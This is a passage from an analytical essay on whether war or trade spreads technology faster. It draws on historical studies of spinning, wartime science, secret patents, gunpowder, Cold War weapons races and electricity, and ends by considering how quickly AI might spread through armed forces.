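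France already knew how to spin by machine before the blockade, so the blockade did not bring it that knowledge. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies, compared with about 18,000 in Britain. Britain prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but French spies and manufacturers got hold of the machines. Before the Revolution, the French government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. One mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. French mills still couldn't compete, and at the start of the blockade their yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

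France had begun to use mechanised spinning before the war, and the blockade led it to use more. The blockade made British yarn expensive, so French mills found customers and stayed in business long enough for their workers to improve with practice. A high tariff could have done the same in peacetime. Mechanisation was fastest where contact with Britain became hardest, whereas if war had carried British know-how into France, we might expect it to have been fastest where contact remained easiest. The study compares French departments with one another, so it can't show whether France as a whole mechanised sooner than it would have in peacetime.

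The effect lasted long after the blockade. Each extra spindle that protection gave a department in 1812 was associated with about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. According to Juhász (2018), the published version, the protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, but only up to the second half of the nineteenth century. Export controls on AI chips could protect a rival's chipmakers in a similar way, because they also cut off competing imports. But Juhász, speaking to the American Economic Association (2017), urged caution about applying her result today, because multinational firms can now move technology and people between countries much more easily.

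### Science after 1914

War can cut scientists off from their foreign colleagues even when no trade is involved. Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) calculates these times from the dates librarians stamped on each issue. Delivery still took about 100 days in the early 1920s.

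Conferences also nearly stopped. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its wartime partners until 1926. Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the international mathematics congress in 1912, but none in 1920 or 1924.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on the spread of knowledge by examining the references in papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to recent research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers about as much as before, relative to prewar work from home, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer papers, rather than that they read them and refused to cite them out of patriotism.

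The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on top research from the enemy side before the war, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on top research from home, such as American biologists. They estimate that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

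War disrupted science in many other ways, but most should have affected both groups. The result also held when the researchers left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allowed for separate changes in each field on each side. It's harder to separate the war's effect from that of the boycott, which lasted longer than the fighting and was the scientists' own choice. A war today would not delay a paper that anyone can read online, though it could still stop visits, joint projects and publication.

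### Secret patents

In the Second World War, the American government also hid its own inventors' work. A law of July 1940 let the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one in 25 applications. At the height of the war, it ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

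Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied whether these orders slowed later invention. The government chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing them with other patents would be misleading. Gross used the government's decision to lift nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared each secret invention with other patents filed in the same year and field.

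For firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original, and it later faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work rather than permanently prevented it. Gross found no such effect among firms with government research contracts, or in the full sample. One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to a trusted supplier. He had no record of citations before 1947, when the patent office began printing them, so his data miss some follow-up work.

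Secrecy delayed commercial use as well. About 10 percent of the new chemical terms in ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. In books scanned by Google, use of the new terms from secret patents jumped in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions from the public. It doesn't show how much they kept from Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, because those countries also had spies.

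### What allies shared

Most of the foreign filings that the American patent office allowed during the war were in Britain, which had its own secrecy programme. The two countries had begun exchanging their most valuable military secrets in September 1940, when a British mission organised by the scientist Henry Tizard came to Washington. The United States was still neutral, but France had just fallen and Britain needed American factories.

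The mission brought plans and reports on jet engines, explosives and atomic research. Its most important item was the cavity magnetron, a device small enough to hold in one hand that generated powerful short-wavelength radio waves. Physicists at the University of Birmingham had built the first one in February 1940. It made radar accurate and compact enough for aircraft to find ships and other aircraft at night. Before the end of the year, Bell Laboratories was making copies, and a large new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was designing radar sets around them.

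The Americans could also ask the British questions, whereas Tupolev's engineers could not ask Boeing. When Bell's engineers X-rayed the sample, they found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six. A member of the mission called Britain and learned that the makers had tried several versions and sent the one with eight.

Germany got the magnetron three years after its invention, from a British bomber that it shot down near Rotterdam in February 1943. German night fighters began using radar based on it only in the last months of the war. Britain had given the magnetron to the United States about seven months after its invention. This is a single device, and Bell Laboratories was unusually well equipped to copy it, but war probably did speed the transfer to the United States. Britain had kept its radar work secret in peacetime and might not have shared the magnetron without the threat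 of defeat.

Allies don't always share what they know. The United States refused to give Britain's Tizard Mission the Norden bombsight, and it later refused to supply B-29s to the Soviet Union. In 1946, Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Iaria and colleagues found that after the First World War began in 1914, scientists cited recent work from allied countries less, though citations of recent enemy work fell further. The journal *Nature* took 10 days to reach Harvard from Britain before the war and 27 during it.

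### Scientists diverted and killed

Researchers who spend a war on weapons have less time for other work. By 1943, American patent applications had fallen by nearly 50 percent, according to Gross. Research probably fell by less, because some of the applications that were never filed may have been for trivial inventions, and wartime engineers solved many problems without patenting the answers.

The effect of deaths is harder to assess. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists in their study did not die at unusually high rates during the First World War. But they studied people who had already published, mostly university teachers, so they missed young recruits who had not yet published. In a post on Crooked Timber, John Quiggin notes that about half of the class of 1914 at the École Normale Supérieure, an elite French college, died in that war.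 The physicist Henry Moseley had already made important discoveries about atomic structure when he was killed at Gallipoli at 27. War can also destroy the work itself. Allied bombing wrecked three early computers that the German engineer Konrad Zuse had built, and he could not resume his work for years.

Quiggin uses these losses in his argument that war speeds up development but holds back research, by moving scientists from basic questions to whatever the armed forces need immediately. He points out that the research behind penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft, which people often credit to the Second World War, dates from the 1920s and 1930s. If he is right, a war can bring existing ideas into use sooner while leaving fewer new ones to spread afterwards.

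Readers of the post raised two good objections. One argued that governments normally spend too little on science, so a war may bring spending closer to the right level, even if the same spending in peacetime would be better still. Another argued that wartime projects such as the B-29 used far more money and people than basic research ever had, so most of those resources must have come from household consumption and postponed investment rather than from other science. Gross also cites his work with Bhaven Sampat, which suggests that American wartime research led to new firms and industries.

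War both hindered and helped the spread of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and by early 1941 a team at Oxford had shown that it could treat infections, so the basic research owed little to wartime spending. British firms were too busy with other war work to produce much of it, but the war also made the need for it more urgent. Two of the Oxford scientists went to the United States that summer to teach Americans how to make it, and by the Normandy landings of 1944 American factories were making enough for the Allied wounded.

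## Measured speeds of military and civilian diffusion

Penicillin took about sixteen years to get from Alexander Fleming's laboratory to mass production in American factories. Whether that was fast depends on how long technologies usually take to spread, and most systematic measurements cover civilian technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

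### Civilian technologies

In many countries nobody recorded when the first telephone or tractor arrived. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the date from the shape of later usage figures. In simplified form, their method fits this equation to each country's figures:

log(use) = a + b × year + c × log(year - year of invention - lag)

The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives, then flattens. For a technology from 1900 observed in 1950, the number inside the last logarithm is 40 in a country with a lag of 10 years and 10 in a country with a lag of 40 years, so one more year adds 2.5 percent to it in the first country and 10 percent in the second. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore suggests a recent arrival. The number a reflects how much a country uses the technology in the long run.

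For some countries, the method gives an arrival date earlier than the technology's invention. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn obtained plausible and precise lags for about two thirds of the cases with enough data. These lags averaged 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries explained only 18 percent. Any weapon can therefore seem to have spread quickly or slowly, depending on which civilian technology we compare it with.

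Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average lag was 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles, 49 for telephones, 36 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. They also compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. The table shows what their trend lines imply for technologies from three years.

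| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

The difference in lags shrank from 42 years to about 4, while the difference in intensity of use, adjusted for the size of each economy, grew. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the trends in diffusion account for three quarters of this increase. Lags mattered more in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth, so a country can now get a technology almost as soon as richer countries do and still fall further behind them if it uses the technology less.

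Late adopters can catch up somewhat on every technology and still have a larger remaining gap on the newer ones, so this finding is compatible with an earlier one that seems to contradict it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* followed each technology as it aged and found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years.

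In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data to 2023 and added newer technologies, for a total of 31. The average lag was 41 years, but only 2 years for 4G mobile networks. They found that the gap in intensity of use between rich and developing economies was narrowing for 2G, 3G and 4G, but for these networks they counted everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone.

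Some of the fall in lags may be a result of how they are measured. Norway launched 4G in 2009, so no country could have shown a lag of more than 14 years by 2023. The measured lag also depends on the start date. Fink and colleagues found a lag of 37 years for electric cars because they counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype. But the acceleration is too large and too old for measurement alone to explain. Comin and Hobijn found it throughout the two centuries they studied, including long before the digital revolution.

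None of these studies recorded whether a technology arrived through trade, war or migration, but the timing suggests that trade volume can't be the whole explanation. Comin and Mestieri note that world trade fell with the First World War and did not regain its earlier level until the 1970s, yet technologies from the early twentieth century still spread faster than those from the nineteenth.

### Military patents

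Few comparable figures exist for weapons, and Turchin and colleagues' century-by-century record is too coarse to provide them. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, used patents instead. Most researchers had argued, mainly from case studies, that secrecy, export controls and special purchasing rules keep military inventions from spreading.

Schmid collected 17,735 inventions that the 35 largest filers of military patents, such as Boeing and Raytheon, had patented between 2006 and 2010. Of these, 2,112 were military. He counted how many later patents cited each one and fitted an equation of this form:

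expected citations = e^(a + b × military + other characteristics)

Here "military" is 1 for a military patent and 0 for a civilian one. The other characteristics were the number of technical fields the patent covered, the number of earlier works it cited, the number of jurisdictions where the owner had filed it and the year of application. Both kinds of patent came from the same organisations, which also made the comparison fairer, since a famous firm may attract more citations whatever it invents.

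Schmid estimated that military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations than similar civilian ones, with a margin of error from about 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more. Without the American patents, the estimate was about 10 percent fewer (from 21 percent fewer to 2 percent more). Based on this study, a large overall difference is unlikely, but outside the United States, military inventions may well spread somewhat less than civilian ones.

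Schmid suggests that military funding may offset the barriers to the spread of military knowledge by going disproportionately to general-purpose technologies, which improve over time and find uses throughout an economy. He did not test this.

Patent citations are a poor measure of diffusion between states. They show how much later inventors built on an idea, but those inventors may work in the same country as the original inventor. Schmid's counts came from patent offices in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain and from two international systems, so they miss work that inventors patented only in China or Russia. They also miss secret inventions, tacit knowledge, weapons that an army uses without improving, and weapons that a government copies from stolen drawings.

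*Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) measured how long 63,615 military inventions from 2002 to 2012 took to receive their first citation. The average was 1,294 days for a citation from another military patent and 1,309 days for one from a civilian patent, so crossing into civilian use took hardly any longer. But in the field that includes weapons and ammunition, the first military citation came 402 days before the first civilian one. Only 26 percent of inventions in that field ever received a civilian citation, compared with 64 percent in electrical engineering.

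Manuel Acosta and colleagues studied about 600 weapons and ammunition patents from 1998 to 2003. According to Caviggioli and colleagues, Acosta's team found that later civilian patents most often cited inventions by British, French and American companies. Acosta's later work found that military knowledge is more likely to reach civilian patents when the original invention has both military and civilian uses. But Schmid points out that Acosta's team studied only military inventions, so their results can't show whether weapons spread more slowly than civilian goods. Together, these studies suggest that military inventions with civilian uses, such as a radar circuit, spread very differently from those without, such as an artillery fuse, and that an average for "military technology" depends mostly on how many of each kind it includes.

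Caviggioli and colleagues also found that the first civilian citation from abroad came 177 days later than the first from the same country. This delay is short, and it is one of the few direct measurements of how much a border slows the spread of military knowledge. However, patent examiners tend to cite documents from their own country, which would exaggerate the delay. The researchers also left out China's patent office because they could not reliably identify Chinese military firms.

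### Races between superpowers

Lags were much shorter during the Cold War. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed some strategically important technology races while considering how far ahead a leading AI project might get. The table gives the first successful tests or flights for five technologies on his list. China is the only other state to have achieved all five.

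| Technology | First | Second | Lag | China | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | October 1964 | 19 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | June 1967 | 15 years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | May 1980 | 23 years |
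| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | April 1970 | 13 years |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months | October 2003 | 42 years |

Some of these lags depend on the choice of milestone. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1953 that got less than half of its energy from fusion, and counting it would reduce the hydrogen bomb lag to nine months. The United States sent an astronaut into space, though not into orbit, 23 days after the Soviet Union's first orbital flight. For missiles, the choice can change which country came first. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States declared its first missiles ready for use in 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union formally accepted its own into service.

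It would be a mistake to set these lags of four years or less against the civilian average of 45. The Cold War figures measure how long the fastest follower took, while the civilian figures average over every country with usable data. The difference can be enormous even when the technology spreads in exactly the same way. Suppose that 40 countries each have the same chance of adopting a technology in any given year, independently of one another, and wait 40 years on average. Then

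average wait for the first follower = average wait ÷ number of countries = 40 ÷ 40 = 1 year

A technology with an average lag of 40 years could easily reach a second country within a year or two. China's lags of 13 to 42 years are a better comparison, though China was not an average country either. It had Soviet help with missiles and nuclear technology until 1960, and it gave both programmes very high priority.

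Many of the short lags also do not measure diffusion. In 1955, the United States announced that it planned to launch a satellite, more than two years before the Soviet Union launched the first one. The Soviet launch made the Americans hurry, but they did not learn how to build a satellite from it. Both countries started from German rocketry after 1945 and then worked in parallel. Only the fission bomb clearly involved copying the rival's design.

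Superpowers also had money, factories and scientists that most states lacked, and they used them to pursue the same goals at the same time while trying to stop other states from catching up. Only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test, partly because the states that have them refuse to sell them, whereas a phone company wants as many customers as it can get.

### Gunpowder

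Gunpowder allows a test over a longer period, because it spread across a continent through both war and trade. A Chinese military manual of 1044, the *Wujing Zongyao*, gives three recipes for gunpowder. The Song dynasty, which ruled most of China, knew gunpowder was valuable, and by 1076 it had banned the sale of saltpetre and sulphur to foreigners.

War spread gunpowder weapons within East Asia despite the ban. The Jin, a dynasty from Manchuria, captured the Song capital of Kaifeng and its workshops in 1127, and by 1221 they were using iron-cased bombs against Song cities. The Mongols faced such bombs when they besieged the Jin at Kaifeng in 1232. They conquered the Jin two years later, and in 1274 they threw bombs at the samurai defending Japan. Each victor gained the loser's craftsmen, so the Mongols did not need to work out the recipe themselves.

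How gunpowder travelled west is much less certain. In the 1240s Ibn al-Baytar, a botanist from Muslim Spain who worked in Egypt and Syria, called saltpetre "snow of China". In 1267 the English friar Roger Bacon described firecrackers as a children's toy. Around 1280 the Syrian writer Hasan al-Rammah recorded many gunpowder recipes and called several of the devices Chinese. The first firm evidence of guns in Europe is from 1326, when the government of Florence ordered metal cannon and an English manuscript included a picture of one.

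The case that Mongol armies spread gunpowder rests partly on a Persian historian's report that Hülegü, the Mongol prince who took Baghdad in 1258, had brought a thousand households of Chinese siege specialists with him, including men who threw "naphtha". The word originally meant petroleum, but Arabic writers later used it for gunpowder as well, so it is unclear which these men threw. The historian Stephen Haw thinks the Mongols used gunpowder widely and spread it. Timothy May, another historian of the Mongols, objects that there is no concrete evidence that they used it regularly outside China.

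The case for travellers is circumstantial too. A Flemish friar, William of Rubruck, visited the Mongol court in the 1250s, and Bacon later discussed the journey with him. But William's surviving report does not mention gunpowder. Ibn al-Baytar's description is perhaps the best evidence for peaceful contact, since he died ten years before Hülegü reached Baghdad, though Mongol armies had already been in Iran for a generation. Bacon's firecracker also looks more like something a traveller would bring home than something an army would leave behind. It seems most likely that people carried the recipe along roads that the conquests had made safer, but no document proves it.

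Gunpowder took 223 years to get from the Chinese manual to Bacon. Guns spread much faster, appearing in Europe about 30 to 40 years after the earliest surviving Chinese examples. Archaeologists date the oldest surviving metal gun, from Manchuria, to about 1288, and the oldest gun inscribed with a date is from 1298. The lag is close to the average for civilian technologies in modern times. However, older Chinese guns may have been lost, which would make the lag longer, and Europeans who already had gunpowder may have invented the gun independently.

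Guns spread across Europe in about two generations. Attackers used them at Cividale in northern Italy in 1331, the English had them at Crécy in 1346, and the defenders of Moscow were firing them by 1382. European rulers fought often enough to want guns, and bell founders already knew how to cast large metal objects. In the late fourteenth century, Europeans began producing their own saltpetre, and gunpowder became much cheaper over the following decades.

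### Paper, the compass and printing

Paper seems to have spread far more slowly than gunpowder. Chinese tradition credits an official named Cai Lun with inventing it in 105 CE, though archaeologists have found older scraps. After reaching Baghdad, papermaking spread to Muslim Spain by about 1150 and to Fabriano, in Italy, by the 1270s. Paper took more than 1,100 years to reach Christian Europe from China, about five times as long as gunpowder. This difference might seem like strong evidence that war spreads technology faster than trade, especially since prisoners taken at the Battle of Talas probably did not carry papermaking west.

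But paper began to spread more than nine centuries earlier, when far less moved between China and Europe. The compass is a fairer comparison because it dates from about the same time as gunpowder. The manual of 1044 that gives the gunpowder recipes also describes a fish-shaped piece of magnetised iron that floats on water and shows soldiers which way is south. About 145 years later, around 1190, the English scholar Alexander Neckam described sailors using a magnetic needle. The compass therefore appeared in Europe well before gunpowder and before the Mongol conquests. Europeans may have discovered it independently. If it did come from China, it may have spread through trade, since the people who used it at sea were mostly merchants.

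Printing is harder to use as a test of long-distance diffusion. The Chinese were printing from carved blocks by the eighth century and had movable type by the 1040s. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, by about 1454, but historians have found no good evidence that he knew about Asian movable type. Printing is better evidence of how fast a civilian technology could spread within Europe. By 1480, printers were working in about 110 European towns, from Italy to England.

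Printers spread mainly by looking for customers. War may have helped, because soldiers sacked Mainz in 1462 during a feud between two archbishops, and some of its printers left. But Strasbourg and Bamberg already had presses, and Gutenberg's former workers had good reason to set up where they would have no competition. The printing press seems to have crossed Europe in about half the time that guns had taken a century earlier. Later technologies generally spread faster, so this doesn't prove that books spread faster than weapons, but it doesn't support the opposite view either.

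### The speeds side by side

| What spread | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 civilian technologies | Invention to adoption, average country | 45 years |
| Personal computers | Invention to adoption, average of 62 countries | 14 years |
| Five Cold War technologies | First superpower to second | 4 months to 4 years |
| The same five | First superpower to China | 13 to 42 years |
| Gunpowder | Chinese recipe to first European description | 223 years |
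| Compass | Chinese description to first European one | About 145 years |
| Guns within Europe | Florence to Moscow | 56 years |
| Printing within Europe | Mainz to about 110 towns | About 25 years |

The fairest comparisons are between gunpowder and the compass, which left China in the same period, and between guns and printing, which spread across the same continent a century apart. In both cases, the civilian technology spread at least as fast as the military one. China's delays in acquiring Cold War weapons can be roughly compared with modern civilian lags, and the two ranges overlap. The lags between the superpowers are not comparable with either range, because they cover only the fastest follower, which was often already working on the same technology.

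The weak form of the claim holds. War passed gunpowder from the Song to the Jin and then to the Mongols despite an export ban, and trade probably could not have done so while the ban was in force. The strong form does not hold. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet reached dozens of countries within about 15 years because companies wanted to sell them, and no weapon in the table spread to so many states so quickly. A war would probably have delayed them, since enemies lose most of their trade with each other. The comparison is fair even though governments withhold their best weapons, because they do so mainly out of rivalry, and the resulting delay is part of how war and the fear of it affect diffusion.

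## From having a technology to using it well

Most of those dates record when a technology arrived, and its benefits can take decades longer to appear. Industrial dynamos, the machines that made electric power practical for factories, date from the 1870s. Yet electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, and electricity did not have its full effect on factory productivity until the 1920s.

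*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains why. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. An owner who swapped the engine for an electric motor but kept the belts saved very little energy. The big gains came only when each machine had its own motor, which meant rebuilding the factory around a different way of working.

Armies can also have a technology before they learn to use it well. By the middle of the nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move its forces quickly, and that other armies then reorganised to do the same.

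### Money and organisation

Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate, as well as money to buy or build the equipment. Together these make up its adoption capacity. A state that lacks either may try and fail, or look for an alternative such as an alliance.

The money needed depends on the technology's unit cost and on whether businesses also want it, since commercial demand tends to make it cheaper. To judge whether an armed force can reorganise, Horowitz considers how broadly it defines its main task, how much it spends on research and how old it is. He admits that arguments about an organisation's openness can become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an armed force can adopt something until it has tried.

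The two requirements give four possible outcomes.

| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, and early adopters soon lose their lead | Flexible newcomers gain on rich but rigid powers |
| **High cost** | Spreads mainly among rich states, which pull further ahead | Spreads slowly, and early adopters keep their lead longest |

Britain put the first flat-decked aircraft carrier into service in 1918, and the United States and Japan each had one by the end of 1922. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

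Britain had more carriers than either Japan or the United States in September 1939. Just over two years later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers operating together. The British had part of the idea, since planes from one of their carriers had crippled Italian battleships at Taranto in 1940. But they faced organisational obstacles that included both the admirals' attachment to battleships and the Royal Air Force's control of naval aircraft for most of the period between the wars.

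Later adopters struggled too. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and, in Horowitz's judgement, failed. In 2018 he thought China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012 and its third in 2025.

Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but in Horowitz's scheme they require less reorganisation, since an air force can drop an atomic bomb from much the same kind of bomber it already flies. Ten states have built them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964. Israel is thought to have had one by about 1967. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

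Cost only partly explains this list. China, Pakistan and North Korea were all poor when they first tested a nuclear bomb, while West Germany and Japan could have afforded one but relied on American protection.

The number of navies that have adopted carriers depends on whether adoption means owning one or being able to fight a war with them. About fifteen navies have operated carriers with aeroplanes since 1918, and more than half of them started with a ship that another country had built. Most had only one or two small carriers and could not have fought as Japan and the United States did in 1942. Carriers could therefore be harder to adopt than nuclear weapons, even though more navies have had carriers than states have had nuclear weapons.

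Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but requires an unusual organisation. Among 233 terrorist groups, he found that the less flexible ones were less likely to adopt it. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, reported that the results no longer supported the theory after they corrected problems in his research design. They still think organisation matters, and found in other work that organisational constraints limit the spread of drone warfare.

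### Technologies that spread through a whole economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, shift power towards states that spread them through the whole economy, rather than states that invent them or dominate a new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes America's rise largely to the spread of machine tools and mass production, which depended on training many ordinary engineers. America's size and natural resources must also have helped.

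Ding and Dafoe extended this argument to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen armed forces through many separate uses rather than one decisive weapon, and to make industry more productive so the country can produce more arms. They expect the largest effects to take decades. Their "industrial dependency hypothesis" is that armed forces gain most if they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. A navy can train a few specialists to run one kind of weapon, but electrifying everything it does takes far more engineers than it can train by itself.

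They tested these ideas on the history of electricity in war.

| Use of electricity | Introduced | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | About half the battle fleet by 1914 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in the German air force |
| Electrically powered machine guns in the US Army | 1950s | 1960s |

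Radio took only fourteen years to spread through the British navy, so a single use of a technology can spread fairly quickly. Learning to use radio waves took much longer overall because new uses kept appearing. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated the waves in 1888, but radar became important only in the Second World War. Machine guns are weaker evidence of delay, since armies may have had little use for them earlier.

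People caused part of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even experts misjudged which uses would matter. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity to the Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

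To test the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, which its industry could not replace when the First World War cut off the imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army was so short of telephones and trained operators that the Germans could learn its marching orders from its radio messages. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

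Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so Ding and Dafoe checked whether it also trailed in submarines, which have few civilian uses. It was much closer to Britain there, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is flawed because Russia's weak electrical industry held back its submarines too, leaving it dependent on Germany for their engines. The study covers only one technology and two countries, so it is better evidence of how industrial dependency works than of how often it decides the outcome.

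For AI, they count from the breakthroughs in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timeline, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They note that diffusion may be getting faster, which would bring the date forward.

### Whether AI will take as long as electricity

Software, unlike machinery, can be copied at once. A navy that wanted electric light needed a dynamo for every ship, whereas one that has a working AI model can install it on any ship with suitable computers. Horowitz gives the example of the Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself would look the same from outside, because the difference would be in the software. Training the software can take enormous computing power, but running it takes much less.

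Access can expand very quickly. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026. It did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match.

AI also spreads faster when it fits into existing work. Horowitz predicted in 2018 that Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video, would be relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten any high-status military job. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an official in the programme's parent agency who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. The official has reason to be enthusiastic, and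 processing more targets doesn't necessarily help to win a war, but such a large increase suggests that some military uses of AI will spread before the 2050s.

Other parts of the process are much harder to speed up. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, one warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. The software was ready, but he had not received the training or doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) that might have made him trust it.

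Procurement is slow for similar reasons. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* asks why Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks when many parts of the Pentagon struggle to do so with far more time and money. Both groups can copy software equally fast, so the difference must come mostly from how they buy, test and use it.

AI might shorten some of these delays. Unlike a dynamo, a language model can explain a procedure to its user or write the code that connects two systems. The 2050s therefore look late for the first large effects, though not necessarily for the last. Ding and Dafoe's forecast covers the full range of uses, and the British navy's success with radio in 1914 did not mean that the electrification of war was almost complete.

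### Whether early adopters keep their lead

Ding and Dafoe cite Horowitz as linking commercially driven AI to narrower military gaps, although they add in a footnote that this is only one of his scenarios. In his 2018 article, Horowitz expects military AI to spread rapidly if it remains close to commercial AI, leaving the first country to use it with little lasting advantage. He expects early adopters to keep their lead longer if the most important military uses are ones with no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, or if only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing.

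The Pentagon now relies on commercial models, which favours rapid diffusion, but a country that can run such a model may still be unable to train one or to build the battle software around it. Horowitz warned that a leading power could fall behind if it failed to reorganise. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and he attributed Germany's victory in France to how the Germans combined them.

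The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) thinks the gaps are already narrowing. He argues that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, because smaller states and armed groups can get them too. On this view, states compete largely on how well they adopt the technology. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre wrote that states compete over data, computing power, talent and the institutions that turn AI into something useful. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* similarly describes integrating AI, rather than inventing it, as the real test for the US Air Force.

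Ding and Dafoe agree that adoption matters most but doubt that it will narrow the gap between weak and strong forces. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because adopting a cheap drone is very different from transforming a whole military. An armed group can buy a drone and learn to fly it in a few months, but it can't hire the thousands of engineers needed to put AI into logistics, intelligence, communications and arms production.

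### Eight bottlenecks in the United States military

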